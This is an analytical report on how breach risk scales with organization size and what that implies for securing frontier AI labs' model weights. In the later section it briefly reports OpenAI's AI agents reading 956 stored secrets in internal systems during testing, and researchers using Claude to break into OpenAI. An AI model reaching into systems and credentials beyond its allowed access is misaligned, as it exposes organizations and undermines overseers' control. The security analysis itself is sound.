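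None of the 18 studies randomly assigned organizations to receive a security control. The industry studies also leave out many details of their methods, and companies are unlikely to publish evidence that their own products don't work. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) concludes that policymakers still can't compare how much different measures reduce harm. The evidence suggests that well-maintained controls lower the risk of ordinary attacks, but it doesn't support a precise estimate of how much.

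### Whether spending explains the falling risk of the largest firms

In Cyentia's model, the yearly chance of an incident has fallen for the largest companies since 2008, which might seem to show that security spending works. Spending has risen in recent years, with the average security budget in surveys by IANS and Artico Search going from 0.50% of revenue in 2020 to 0.69% in 2025. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) reports that budgets at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue grew again in 2025, though more slowly than the year before.

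Cyentia reports a fall of between a third and a half, which is at least conceivable. In the Israeli estimates, five additional controls lowered the risk of the most exposed firms from 81% to 58%, a 28% relative reduction. Giant companies may well have added more than five controls since 2008, when two-factor authentication, for example, was much less common.

But the fall itself is uncertain. Nobody has published data that follow the same companies' spending and incidents over this period, so any fall could equally have happened because criminals moved on to easier targets. Stronger defences at large companies might have caused that move, in which case the spending protected those companies but shifted some of the harm to smaller ones.

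The measured rate of non-phishing cyber crime among large UK businesses fell from 15% to 6% in one year, while DSIT found that their technical controls stayed about the same on most measures. Chance or a change in what criminals were doing may therefore explain much of the drop. Security spending probably did lower the largest companies' risk somewhat, since controls seem to work and these companies bought many of them, but the available data can't show how much of any decline it caused.

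## How added systems, suppliers and subsidiaries raise exposure

Large organizations have more security controls than small ones but still report more incidents. A likely reason is that they also have more servers, accounts, suppliers and acquired companies. Each is a possible way in, and an attacker needs only one. Because these parts are connected, an intruder who breaks into an unimportant system can often move on to a valuable one.

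### Many systems with a low failure rate

Suppose a system "fails" when an attacker breaks into it. If a firm has n systems, and each has the same chance p of failing in a year, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The firms in this example are invented.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 20 | 2,000 |
| Yearly chance that a given system fails | 1% | 0.1% |
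| Expected failures a year | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 18% | 86% |

The large firm's failure rate per system is a tenth of the small firm's, but the large firm is almost five times as likely to have a break-in. To match the small firm's 18% chance of a break-in, it would have to cut its failure rate to about 0.01% per system, a hundredth of the small firm's rate.

Systems rarely fail independently. They often run the same software, share an administrator or depend on the same supplier, so they tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of at least one failure is only 0.1%, but a single flaw opens all 2,000 systems at once. For a given failure rate per system, shared weaknesses make break-ins rarer but larger than the formula for independent systems predicts.

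In practice, software flaws cluster within organizations. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used internet scans of more than a million organizations by the ratings company Bitsight to look for flaws listed in the catalog. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps this list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2023, 35% of the organizations had at least one of these flaws on an internet-facing system, and about two-thirds of those had more than one. If the flaws had occurred independently and at the same rate everywhere, only about a fifth of those organizations would have had more than one. Some of this clustering arises because organizations differ in size, and because one out-of-date server can have several flaws.

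### Internet-facing systems by organization size

Among organizations with at least 50,000 employees, 85% had a known-exploited flaw. Edwards attributes this to their larger and more complex networks, not to poorer security. The true share is probably higher, since Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the cataloged flaws from outside.

RiskRecon's *Risk Insights from 10 Years of Breach Event Monitoring of 109,000 Companies* (2023) is the closest real counterpart to the invented calculation. RiskRecon, another ratings company, counted publicly reported breaches from 2012 to 2021. Companies with more than 5,000 internet-facing systems averaged 1.28 breaches over the decade, 64 times as many as companies with 10 or fewer.

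Per system, however, the smallest companies had more breaches than the largest, with at least 2 per 1,000 systems compared with at most 0.26. The largest companies had at least 500 times as many systems as the smallest, so the scaling exponent is at most 0.67 (log 64 ÷ log 500). That is close to the 0.6 for listed companies, although the two exponents use different measures of size. RiskRecon acknowledges that small companies may report a smaller share of their breaches, which would make both exponents too high.

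The number of systems also rises with headcount. Intruder (2026), a company that scans its customers' networks for weaknesses, found that customers with more than 5,000 employees had almost 35 times as many internet-facing systems as those with 51 to 250. Resilient Cyber's *The Perimeter Problem Won't Go Away* puts the average for the larger group at nearly 1,700, which implies about 50 for the smaller one. Intruder describes the risks as growing disproportionately with size, but the number of internet-facing systems may grow more slowly than headcount. If typical firms in the two groups had 120 and 12,000 employees, for example, headcount would differ 100-fold, compared with almost 35-fold for systems.

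Large firms also seem to maintain each system better. Cyentia Institute's *Internet Risk Surface Report*, a study with RiskRecon of 18,000 organizations and five million internet-facing hosts, found that smaller firms had about twice the rate of security findings of larger ones and varied more among themselves. *Study Exposes Breadth of Cyber Risk* (Zurier, 2019) reported rates of severe exposure of 4.6% for organizations with fewer than 10 employees and 1.8% for those with more than 100,000. These are almost certainly percentages of hosts, although the article calls them percentages of companies. At those rates, a tiny firm with 10 hosts would have an average of 0.46 severely exposed hosts, and a very large firm with 10,000 would have 180.

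Cyentia Institute's *From Uncertainty to Understanding*, which covers 40,000 organizations, reports that size and industry together explain only 4.8% of the variation in "risk posture". This suggests that a customer can learn little from a firm's size about how well it looks after its systems. A firm with 10,000 systems may still have more openings than a firm with 10 because it has more systems to attack.

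### Whether large organizations fix a smaller share of their flaws

Large organizations have more flaws than small ones, and the best-known evidence suggests that they don't offset this by fixing a larger share. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 3* (2019) analyzed nearly 300 customers of Kenna Security, a company that helps organizations decide which flaws to fix. A typical organization closed about one in ten of its open flaws each month, regardless of its size or how many flaws it had open.

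A firm with 100,000 open flaws would therefore close 10,000 in a month and have 90,000 left, while a firm with 1,000 would close 100 and have 900 left. The larger firm would still have 100 times as many open flaws, even though it closed 100 times as many.

The high R² (0.93) of the regression behind this result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of open flaws ranged from fewer than a hundred to millions. Over such a range, almost any firm with far more flaws will also close far more, but firms can still differ widely in the share they fix. The best performers closed nearly one in four open flaws a month, and large firms made up 22% of that group, compared with 31% of the sample.

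The same study also measured how long fixes took. For flaws with known exploits, the times were:

| Employees | Days until half were closed | Days until 75% were closed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 56 | 195 |
| 500–5,000 | 60 | 189 |
| More than 5,000 | 64 | 254 |

Large firms took only slightly longer than the others to close half of their flaws, but about two months longer to close three-quarters. Cyentia Institute concludes that complexity outweighs capacity in the long run, possibly because the last flaws are on old or awkward systems, which large firms have more of. The data don't show where the flaws were.

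The one-in-ten figure is out of date. Empirical Security's *Capacity is King* cites a later volume in the same series, from 2022. In that volume, the median organization closed 15.2% of its open flaws a month, while a low-capacity one closed 6.6% and a high-capacity one 27.1%. These figures aren't broken down by organization size, so they don't show whether large and small firms still close the same share. Cisco, which by then owned Kenna, reported that choosing the right flaws to fix reduced exposure more than fixing a larger number did.

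Newer data on speed suggest a bigger gap. In Intruder's index, which covers the year to March 2026, small customers took an average of 14 to 18 days to fix a problem, and those with 5,000 to 10,000 employees took 56. The press release's headline attributes the 56 days to "midmarket" firms, although the release defines those as having 251 to 5,000 employees. The average peaks in the 5,000 to 10,000 group, so the largest customers must be faster. This is compatible with the modeled scores from the Office of Financial Research, in which mid-size firms' defences lag behind their exposure.

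Cyentia Institute's study of 40,000 organizations, however, found that smaller firms struggled more to fix problems and were less likely to fix them in time. The samples probably explain much of the disagreement. Kenna's and Intruder's customers pay for help with finding and fixing flaws, and a 60-person company that does so is unusually careful. RiskRecon's scans, which Cyentia used for the larger study, also cover small companies that have never looked for flaws. Small firms that manage their flaws may well fix them faster than large firms do, even though the average small firm is slower.

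### The current baseline

Verizon's 2026 report has the most recent figures for organizations of all sizes. They come from more than 13,000 organizations and cover flaws in the CISA catalog.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Flaws to fix at the median organization | 11 | 16 |
| Individual instances still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |

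The last row comes from a single contributor and counts every affected machine separately. That contributor recorded 296 million instances in 2024 and 527 million in 2025, from a similar number of organizations. These figures imply that organizations fixed about 216 million instances within 28 days in 2024 and 343 million in 2025. The number fixed rose by almost 60% while the share fixed fell, so organizations can increase the number of flaws they fix and still fall behind when the total grows faster.

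The 26% includes only flaws for which an organization patched every copy. Another 58% were partially fixed. Patching every copy is much harder for a large organization. If each copy independently has a 95% chance of being patched, a firm with five copies will fix all of them 77% of the time, and a firm with 100 copies will do so 0.6% of the time. If one of the 100 copies is missed, the other 99 patches do little to stop an attacker who can reach the unpatched machine.

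Verizon doesn't split these results by size, so they don't show whether large organizations fix a smaller share of their flaws, but they do show how many an ordinary organization leaves unfixed. Exploiting flaws was also the most common way attackers got in, accounting for 31% of the breaches that did not result from employees' mistakes or misuse.

### How attackers enter small and large firms

The Cyentia Institute's 2025 study compares entry methods across three revenue tiers, using public incidents from roughly the past nine years. Stolen or misused accounts were the most common method in every tier. Their share has recently fallen among firms with less than $10 billion in revenue but risen sharply among larger ones. Attacks through a trusted supplier's access have doubled among large organizations. Phishing and attacks on web applications make up a larger share of incidents at firms with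 less than $100 million in revenue than at larger firms, and that share falls as revenue rises. Among smaller firms, attacks on web applications have increased sixfold.

Sprawl could explain this pattern. A company with 100,000 accounts and thousands of suppliers gives an attacker many chances to find a working login, while a small company may have little more than a website and some mailboxes. But better defences could also explain it. If large firms block more phishing and patch their websites faster, accounts and suppliers will make up a larger share of the remaining breaches, even if they are no more dangerous than before.

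These are shares of incidents, not rates. In Cyentia's 2024 figures, a firm with $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue had about 37 times as many recorded incidents as one with $10 million to $100 million. If phishing caused 40% of incidents at the smaller firms and 20% at the larger ones, a larger firm would still have about 18 times as many recorded phishing incidents.

In Verizon's data, by contrast, phishing started a smaller share of breaches at SMBs (fewer than 1,000 employees) than overall, at 9% versus 16%. Exploited flaws started 26% of SMB breaches and 31% of all breaches, and stolen credentials started 13% of each. However, Verizon's SMB cases are unrepresentative, so Cyentia's revenue tiers are probably the better guide.

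### Suppliers

Verizon's data suggest that supplier breaches are a problem for small firms as well as large ones. Third parties were involved in 55% of SMB breaches and 48% of all breaches, the latter up from 30% a year earlier. The 48% includes the SMB cases, so the figure for the remaining breaches is about 45%. The difference between 55% and 45% is unreliable because the SMB sample is unusual, but there is no sign here that small firms depend less on third parties than larger ones do.

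Verizon defines third-party breaches very broadly. It counts cases where an attacker exploits a flaw in a supplier's product on the victim's own network, steals data that the supplier stores, or uses the supplier's connection or login to enter the victim's network. A breach at a dentist's office through a firewall the dentist hasn't updated can therefore count as third-party. RiskRecon attributed only 9% of breaches from 2012 to 2021 to partners, and Cyentia's category of trusted relationships is also much narrower than Verizon's.

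Larger organizations probably have more suppliers. In RiskRecon's data, 2.28% of companies publicly reported a breach in 2020, the worst year of the decade. At that rate, a firm with 500 suppliers should expect about 11 supplier breaches a year. A firm with 20 suppliers would have a 37% chance of at least one, if the breaches were independent. Most of these breaches would not harm the firm. For example, stealing a caterer's customer list doesn't give anyone access to the firm's network. The number of suppliers that hold the firm's sensitive data or can log in to its systems is therefore a better measure of exposure than the total number of suppliers.

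A large customer may also be connected to firms with weaker security than its own. RiskRecon's *Balancing Third-Party Risk* (2024) found that the customer had more internet-facing hosts than the supplier in over half of the relationships it examined. Since small firms have more findings per host, an attacker may find it easier to enter a large company through a small supplier. Adding a supplier can, however, reduce a small firm's exposure. For example, a family business that moves its email to a major cloud provider gets rid of a server that it might never have patched.

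Customers can't fix a supplier's mistakes, and suppliers can be slow to fix them. In Verizon's data on suppliers' cloud systems, only 23% of suppliers had fully fixed accounts with missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication. Resolving half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. RiskRecon found that breaches at a partner took an average of 4.1 months to become public, compared with about 2.2 months for breaches by outside attackers.

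Supplier breaches also violate the independence assumption, because one failure can reach hundreds of customers. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, which covers incidents that affect many organizations, supply-chain compromises caused the largest losses and had the most secondary victims. The median cost of the extreme events was $90 million. Adding a second supplier for the same service doesn't help much if both run the same vulnerable software.

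### Acquisitions

A company that buys another takes on its servers, accounts and suppliers, along with any intruder already in its systems. Attackers broke into the reservation system of Starwood, a hotel group, in 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 and did not discover the intrusion until 2018.

Suppose the large firm from the first example buys the small one. Its systems increase by 1%, from 2,000 to 2,020, but its expected failures increase by 10%, from 2 to 2.2 a year, because each acquired system is ten times as likely to fail as one of its own. Once the buyer brings those systems up to its own standard, the increase in expected failures falls to 1%. If the buyer connects the networks before inspecting the new systems, attackers can use the weakest of them to reach everything else.

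None of the datasets here follows companies through an acquisition, so the size of this effect is unknown. Simple incident rates could mislead, because a merger raises the number of incidents per organization even if the total stays the same. A proper test would compare the two firms' combined incidents before the deal with the merged firm's incidents afterwards. It would also need similar firms that did not merge, since companies may choose targets that are growing quickly or are short of money for IT.

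### Keeping one part of a large firm small

The outcome of a break-in depends on where the intruder can go next. Verizon used attack graphs to study this, which map how each account or permission can lead to others. For example, a low-level user might be able to change the settings of a machine where an administrator later logs in, and then steal the administrator's credentials. In 16% of organizations, an attacker with a low-level foothold had a chance of about 80% or more of reaching a key administrator account or part of the infrastructure. Verizon doesn't give this figure by organization size either.

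Patching alone wouldn't close these paths, because patches help against only about 10% of the known techniques for gaining higher privileges or stealing credentials. Restricting permissions helps against about 65% of them.

Segmentation means dividing a network so that a break-in to one part does not give access to the rest. A large firm can use segmentation to keep its most valuable asset in an area with few systems, users and connections. Suppose 20 of the invented large firm's 2,000 systems are in such an area, and any break-in there exposes the asset. Each break-in elsewhere has some chance of spreading to that area.

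| Chance that a break-in elsewhere spreads to the protected area | Yearly chance that the asset is exposed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 80% | 80% |

The small firm keeps its asset on the same network as its 20 systems, so the asset's risk is 18%. The large firm's asset is safer if fewer than about 9% of break-ins elsewhere in the firm spread to the protected area. In that case, how well the large firm separates its systems matters much more than how many it has.

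The calculation treats each attempt to cross as independent, but a single badly chosen permission may let every intruder through. None of these datasets compares breach rates at firms with and without segmentation, so the benefit in the table is theoretical, as is the benefit of splitting up a company's largest sub-unit.

Complete isolation is also hard to maintain. The protected systems need software updates, backups and administrators, and the people who use them need to move files in and out. An administrator who uses the same password in both parts of the network, or logs in to an ordinary office computer with a privileged account, can reconnect the two parts without changing the network itself. At the median organization in one of Verizon's datasets, about 6% of users reused a password or had the same one as somebody else.

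## Applying the figures to frontier AI laboratories

To use the breach figures to estimate the risk to its model weights, a frontier laboratory would have to identify its size class and assume that its attackers and its most valuable asset resemble those of other companies in that class. Identifying the right class is difficult, and neither assumption holds well.

### Choosing the comparison group

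Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss is a poor guide to what the company can afford to spend on security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's shares rose in value, and puts the company's cash at $131 billion.

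The $16.3 billion probably covers about half a year, because Anthropic was growing fast. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the later figures. The table shows which of the Cyentia Institute's revenue tiers each run rate falls in, and the institute's lower and upper 2022 estimates for that tier.

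| Date | Run rate | Revenue tier | Yearly chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $4 billion | $1 billion to $10 billion | 7% to 17% |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $1 billion to $10 billion | 7% to 17% |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | $10 billion to $100 billion | 14% to 22% |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | $10 billion to $100 billion | 14% to 22% |

The lower estimate doubles between December and April, though the company's real exposure probably did not change that neatly. The other companies in the top tier are also poor matches for Anthropic. Most companies with $47 billion in revenue took decades to get there and built up their security teams along the way, while Anthropic's run rate grew fivefold in five months.

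Market value changes even faster. In April 2026, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) put Anthropic's valuation at around $380 billion. On May 28, investors valued it at $965 billion, above OpenAI's $852 billion. If breaches grow as market value to the power 0.6, as Wheatley and colleagues found for listed companies, Anthropic's expected breaches would have risen by about 75% in seven weeks (2.54^0.6 ≈ 1.75). However, that exponent comes from companies worth between $100 million and $100 billion, and Anthropic's valuation is almost ten times the top of that range, so this estimate is an extrapolation.

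Headcount is the hardest of the three to find. Rankiteo's *Incident Score*, an automatically generated page from a security-score vendor, lists 6,888 employees for what appears to be OpenAI. The source is weak, but the number is good enough for a rough comparison.

This example uses an imaginary laboratory with 7,000 employees, $47 billion in revenue and a market value of $900 billion. The headcount is OpenAI's apparent total, the revenue is Anthropic's run rate, and the market value falls between the two companies' valuations. The ordinary company in the table is also imaginary, and the prediction uses an exponent of 0.6 for every measure.

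| Measure | Ordinary company | Laboratory | Ratio of sizes | Predicted ratio of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 7,000 | 7,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Revenue | $3 billion | $47 billion | 16 | 5 |
| Market value | $6 billion | $900 billion | 150 | 20 |

The laboratory's expected number of breaches is the same as the ordinary company's, five times as high, or twenty times as high, depending on which of the three measures of size is used. For most companies the measures give similar answers because they rise together. At a frontier laboratory they differ widely, and there is no obvious way to choose between them because each tracks a different part of the risk.

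Headcount leaves out software agents that hold credentials. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got into the company's internal systems during testing and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A laboratory that runs thousands of agents has a larger attack surface than one would expect from its headcount.

A better comparison group would be organizations that hold a small number of digital secrets that foreign governments want, such as chip designers, defence contractors and network equipment makers like F5. There are few such organizations, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about thefts. Their breach rate also can't be calculated from the large breach collections, because records of espionage cases so often omit the victim's size.

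### Attackers who choose their target

Most recorded breaches are crimes of opportunity, and only 13% of those in Verizon's collection have an espionage motive. A criminal who wants money can choose among millions of companies, so a firm benefits from being somewhat harder to attack than others. An attacker who wants a particular model's weights can get them only from the laboratory that trained it or from someone else with a copy, and will probably keep trying after a failure.

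The formula for the chance of at least one failure among many systems also works for repeated attempts, if they are independent:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | After 1 attempt | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |

For a laboratory facing 100 attempts to have the same risk as a firm facing one, each attempt must be a hundred times less likely to succeed. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and the defender may notice them. Even so, breach rates for ordinary companies mostly reflect the middle column.

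The standard classification of these attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the US research institute RAND. It covers 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company that Lahav runs. It then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a laboratory could probably keep out:

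| Level | Attackers the laboratory can probably keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed hackers |
| 5 | Operations to which a highly capable state gives top priority |

The levels on this scale do not depend on the laboratory's size. A company with 300 employees would need level 5 if a major power badly wanted its model.

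On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) rates both companies "at or just below" level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta) puts both below it. The ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story.

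Anthropic disputes how the newspaper characterized the assessments, and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because ratings made from outside a company reveal little about its internal networks. But Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers with previously unknown exploits, and it added that no frontier developer could stop them.

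In *Security*, an earlier talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker similarly guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4.

Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. IANS and Artico Search found that security spending averaged 0.69% of revenue. At that rate, a company with $47 billion in revenue would spend about $324 million a year on security, and staffing one monitoring seat around the clock would cost 0.2% of that. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more, and that their spending on cybersecurity didn't match their warnings about risk.

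Part of the problem may be that strong security slows research. The overview *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at the laboratories are trying to improve protection without delaying development. The SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes to turn level 5 into a standard companies could adopt. The overview also notes that most known frontier models from China have openly available weights, so weight theft is a concern only for laboratories that keep their weights closed.

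A security level can't be converted into a yearly breach rate without knowing how often attackers try. Level 3, for example, means that a capable state would probably succeed if it tried hard enough, but nobody outside intelligence agencies has good data on how often states try.

The distinction between criminal and state attackers may also be getting less useful. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals, CyberScoop reported. The cases behind the claim include a group of Chinese undergraduates who were producing exploits. Anthropic caught these cases on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026, so they show that some unskilled attackers have become more capable, but not how many. If the claim is even partly right, a laboratory at level 3 in 2024 could have fallen below that level by 2026 without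 changing anything. Cyentia's incident rates would not reflect this shift, because its data end in 2024.

### One copy is the whole loss

The damage from stealing a hospital's patient records is roughly proportional to the share of records stolen, but one complete copy of a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, and a second theft of the same file adds much less damage. The laboratory therefore needs to know its breach risk per organization rather than per employee.

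The number of sites that hold a copy of the weights matters more than headcount. Suppose each site has a 0.5% chance a year of losing its copy, independently of the others. The laboratory's yearly chance of losing its weights is then 2.5% with 5 sites and 22% with 50. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Some of that capacity will go to training and research, but a data center that serves a model to customers needs a copy of its weights. Commercial success may therefore raise the risk even if headcount stays the same.

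For governments and the public, if the main danger is that a hostile group gets any frontier model, the relevant risk is that at least one laboratory loses one. If five laboratories each have a 5% chance of losing a model in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. The overall risk would be lower if there were only one laboratory, even if its annual chance of losing a model were 10%.

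Dollar losses are a poor measure of the harm from weight theft. IBM's 2026 study includes one cost for an attack on a model itself, an average of $6 million for model inversion, in which an attacker queries a model to reconstruct its training data. IBM links the cost to the difficulty of protecting training data. Even if weight theft had the same recorded cost, $6 million would be 0.0006% of Anthropic's valuation. That cost would include investigators and lawyers, but not a competitor's gain or the harm someone could do with a stolen model. Much of that harm would fall on people with no connection to the laboratory.

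The loss also depends on timing. A stolen model is worth most while it is near the frontier, so a theft that takes two years may be worth little to a commercial rival. The model could still be useful to someone who wanted one with its safeguards removed.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the laboratory's computers, by collecting many of the model's answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused Chinese AI companies of trying to replicate Claude's capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes distillation among seven kinds of harm. Distillation through ordinary customer accounts isn't a breach in the usual sense, so it won't appear in breach statistics.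 Exposure to it probably depends on how many customers a laboratory has and how closely it monitors them, not on the number of staff.

Laboratories also have secrets other than model weights. Faisal reports that on December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. A discovery like that could fit in a few pages of text or in one researcher's memory, so controls that only slow the transfer of very large files out of a network would not protect it.

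### Trade secrets and source code

Thefts of source code, designs and formulas resemble the theft of model weights more than thefts of customer records do. A rate of such thefts by company size would therefore be very useful, but none of the breach datasets includes one. The nearest figure, from the UK survey, suggests that such losses are at least six times as common at affected large businesses as at affected businesses in general, but it is based on about three large businesses.

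IBM (2026) reports that attackers used intellectual property to put pressure on the victim in 31% of ransomware cases. This suggests that ordinary criminals take company secrets fairly often when they find them. Spies, however, have every reason to hide a theft that an extortionist would reveal to the victim. IBM's press release also doesn't split the figure by company size.

The biases are also likely to be worse for trade secrets than for personal data. Breach-notification laws mostly don't cover trade secrets, so the public usually learns of a theft through a lawsuit, a criminal case or a leak to the press. Large companies can afford more lawsuits, which would make them look more exposed to theft than small ones, but they may also have more to lose from admitting a theft, which would have the opposite effect.

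A useful study would start with a fixed list of companies that hold comparable secrets, such as every chip designer above a certain size. It would ask each company confidentially about confirmed thefts over ten years, though it would still miss thefts that nobody noticed.

### The laboratories' own record

The laboratories' own incidents avoid the problem of choosing a comparison group. There are not many public cases, and they vary a great deal.

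Model weights have leaked after companies gave copies to outsiders. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta started giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of an older Mistral model. There is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a frontier laboratory and taking the weights of a leading closed model.

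In another intrusion, in early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article republished in The Star. The stolen details may be among the company's most valuable assets, which would make this a serious compromise.

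In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they reached private code and calls the attack security testing. An analyst counting malicious breaches would therefore leave it out. The attack is still evidence of how difficult it was to break into OpenAI, and three people with a commercially available model are much weaker attackers than a state intelligence service.

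Attackers have also reached a frontier laboratory through a software supplier. In May 2026, they planted malware in TanStack, a widely used set of free software components. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the malware affected two employees' devices and copied some credentials from the code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its intellectual property. The company replaced the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI, because they were also stored in those repositories.

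OpenAI was already rolling out settings that would have blocked the malware, but the rollout was staged and had not yet reached the two devices. Partial coverage like this also weakens multi-factor authentication at large companies.

In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers. Such files would be valuable to a competitor even if they included no model weights. People could also gain inside access by getting hired under false identities, and North Korean workers have reportedly sought remote jobs in AI, among other fields.

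Half of these cases involve OpenAI, but that doesn't show that OpenAI is less secure than its competitors. It is one of the most closely watched companies in the world, and it published the account of the TanStack attack itself. A laboratory that had the same incident and didn't disclose it would appear to have a better record. The forum theft became public more than a year after it happened, through two people familiar with it. There may well be other incidents that haven't become public.

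### What an absence of known thefts can rule out

Suppose five laboratories have each gone four years without a known theft of weights from their own systems. That makes 20 laboratory-years with no event. If the chance of a theft were p a year at every laboratory, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

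(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p ≈ 14%

A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives almost the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of years (3 ÷ 20 = 15%). A clean record of this length is therefore compatible with an annual risk anywhere from negligible to about one in seven.

This assumes that every theft becomes known. If only a fraction d would, the bound has to be divided by d:

| Laboratory-years without a known theft | All thefts become known | Half do | One in five does |
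|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 30% | 75% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Five laboratories would need 60 years to accumulate the 300 laboratory-years in the last row.

If every theft becomes known, the chance of a clean record over 20 laboratory-years is 82% when the true risk is 1% a year and 12% when it is 10%. A clean record therefore favors the lower risk by about 7 to 1. If only one theft in five becomes known, the chances are 96% and 67%, and the record favors the lower risk by only 1.4 to 1.

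Counting the Meta and Mistral leaks as events would change the calculation. With two events in 20 laboratory-years, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32% a year. With one, it runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Someone worried about weights reaching the wrong hands should include the leaks, but a laboratory that never gives its weights to customers can reasonably leave them out. The analyst should decide whether to count them before looking at the result, and should apply the same rule to the denominator, so that including Mistral's leak means including its other years too.

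The years also should not count equally, because a model from 2022 was worth much less to a foreign government than one from 2026. Four years without a known incident may include only one in which anyone tried very hard. Counting only that year for five laboratories gives an upper bound of 45%.

### Surveys and scans of AI companies

Two other sources cover AI specifically and have larger samples. In IBM's 2026 study, more than 20% of organizations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%).

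IBM studied only organizations that had already had a breach, so the 20% is not the chance that an AI model will be attacked. If, for example, 10% of organizations had a breach in a year and a fifth of those breaches targeted AI, 2% of organizations would have a breach targeting AI that year. The participants were also mostly ordinary users of AI, such as banks and energy companies. An attack on a bank's customer-service chatbot counts toward the 20%, even though the bank may never have had the weights of the model behind it.

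The causes are more useful than the percentage because they suggest that attackers usually reach AI systems through the ordinary software around them. A laboratory has much more of that software than most companies do, since it sells access to its models over the internet.

The second source is a 2025 study by the cloud-security company Wiz, which searched GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for secrets leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. A "secret" is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* reports that Wiz went further than the usual automated scans by including old versions of files and deleted copies.

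Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* reports that Wiz found working secrets from 65% of the companies. Since 65% of 50 is 32.5, the denominator was probably slightly smaller than 50. The affected companies had a combined valuation of more than $400 billion, or about $12 billion on average, so most were far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic is now.

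In the study, one company with no public code repositories and only 14 members leaked a secret. The largest company without a leak had 60 repositories and 28 members. TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub* concludes that size is not a reliable signal of security maturity.

But the same facts could also support the opposite conclusion. If the largest company without a leak had only 28 members, every larger company had leaked something. One would expect this if each additional programmer and repository is another chance to make a mistake. It also fits Wiz's starting assumption, described in ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, that any big company with a large presence on GitHub probably has some exposed secrets. The 14-member company shows that small companies can leak too, but it doesn't show that they leak as often. Settling the question would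 require the share of companies with leaks in each size group.

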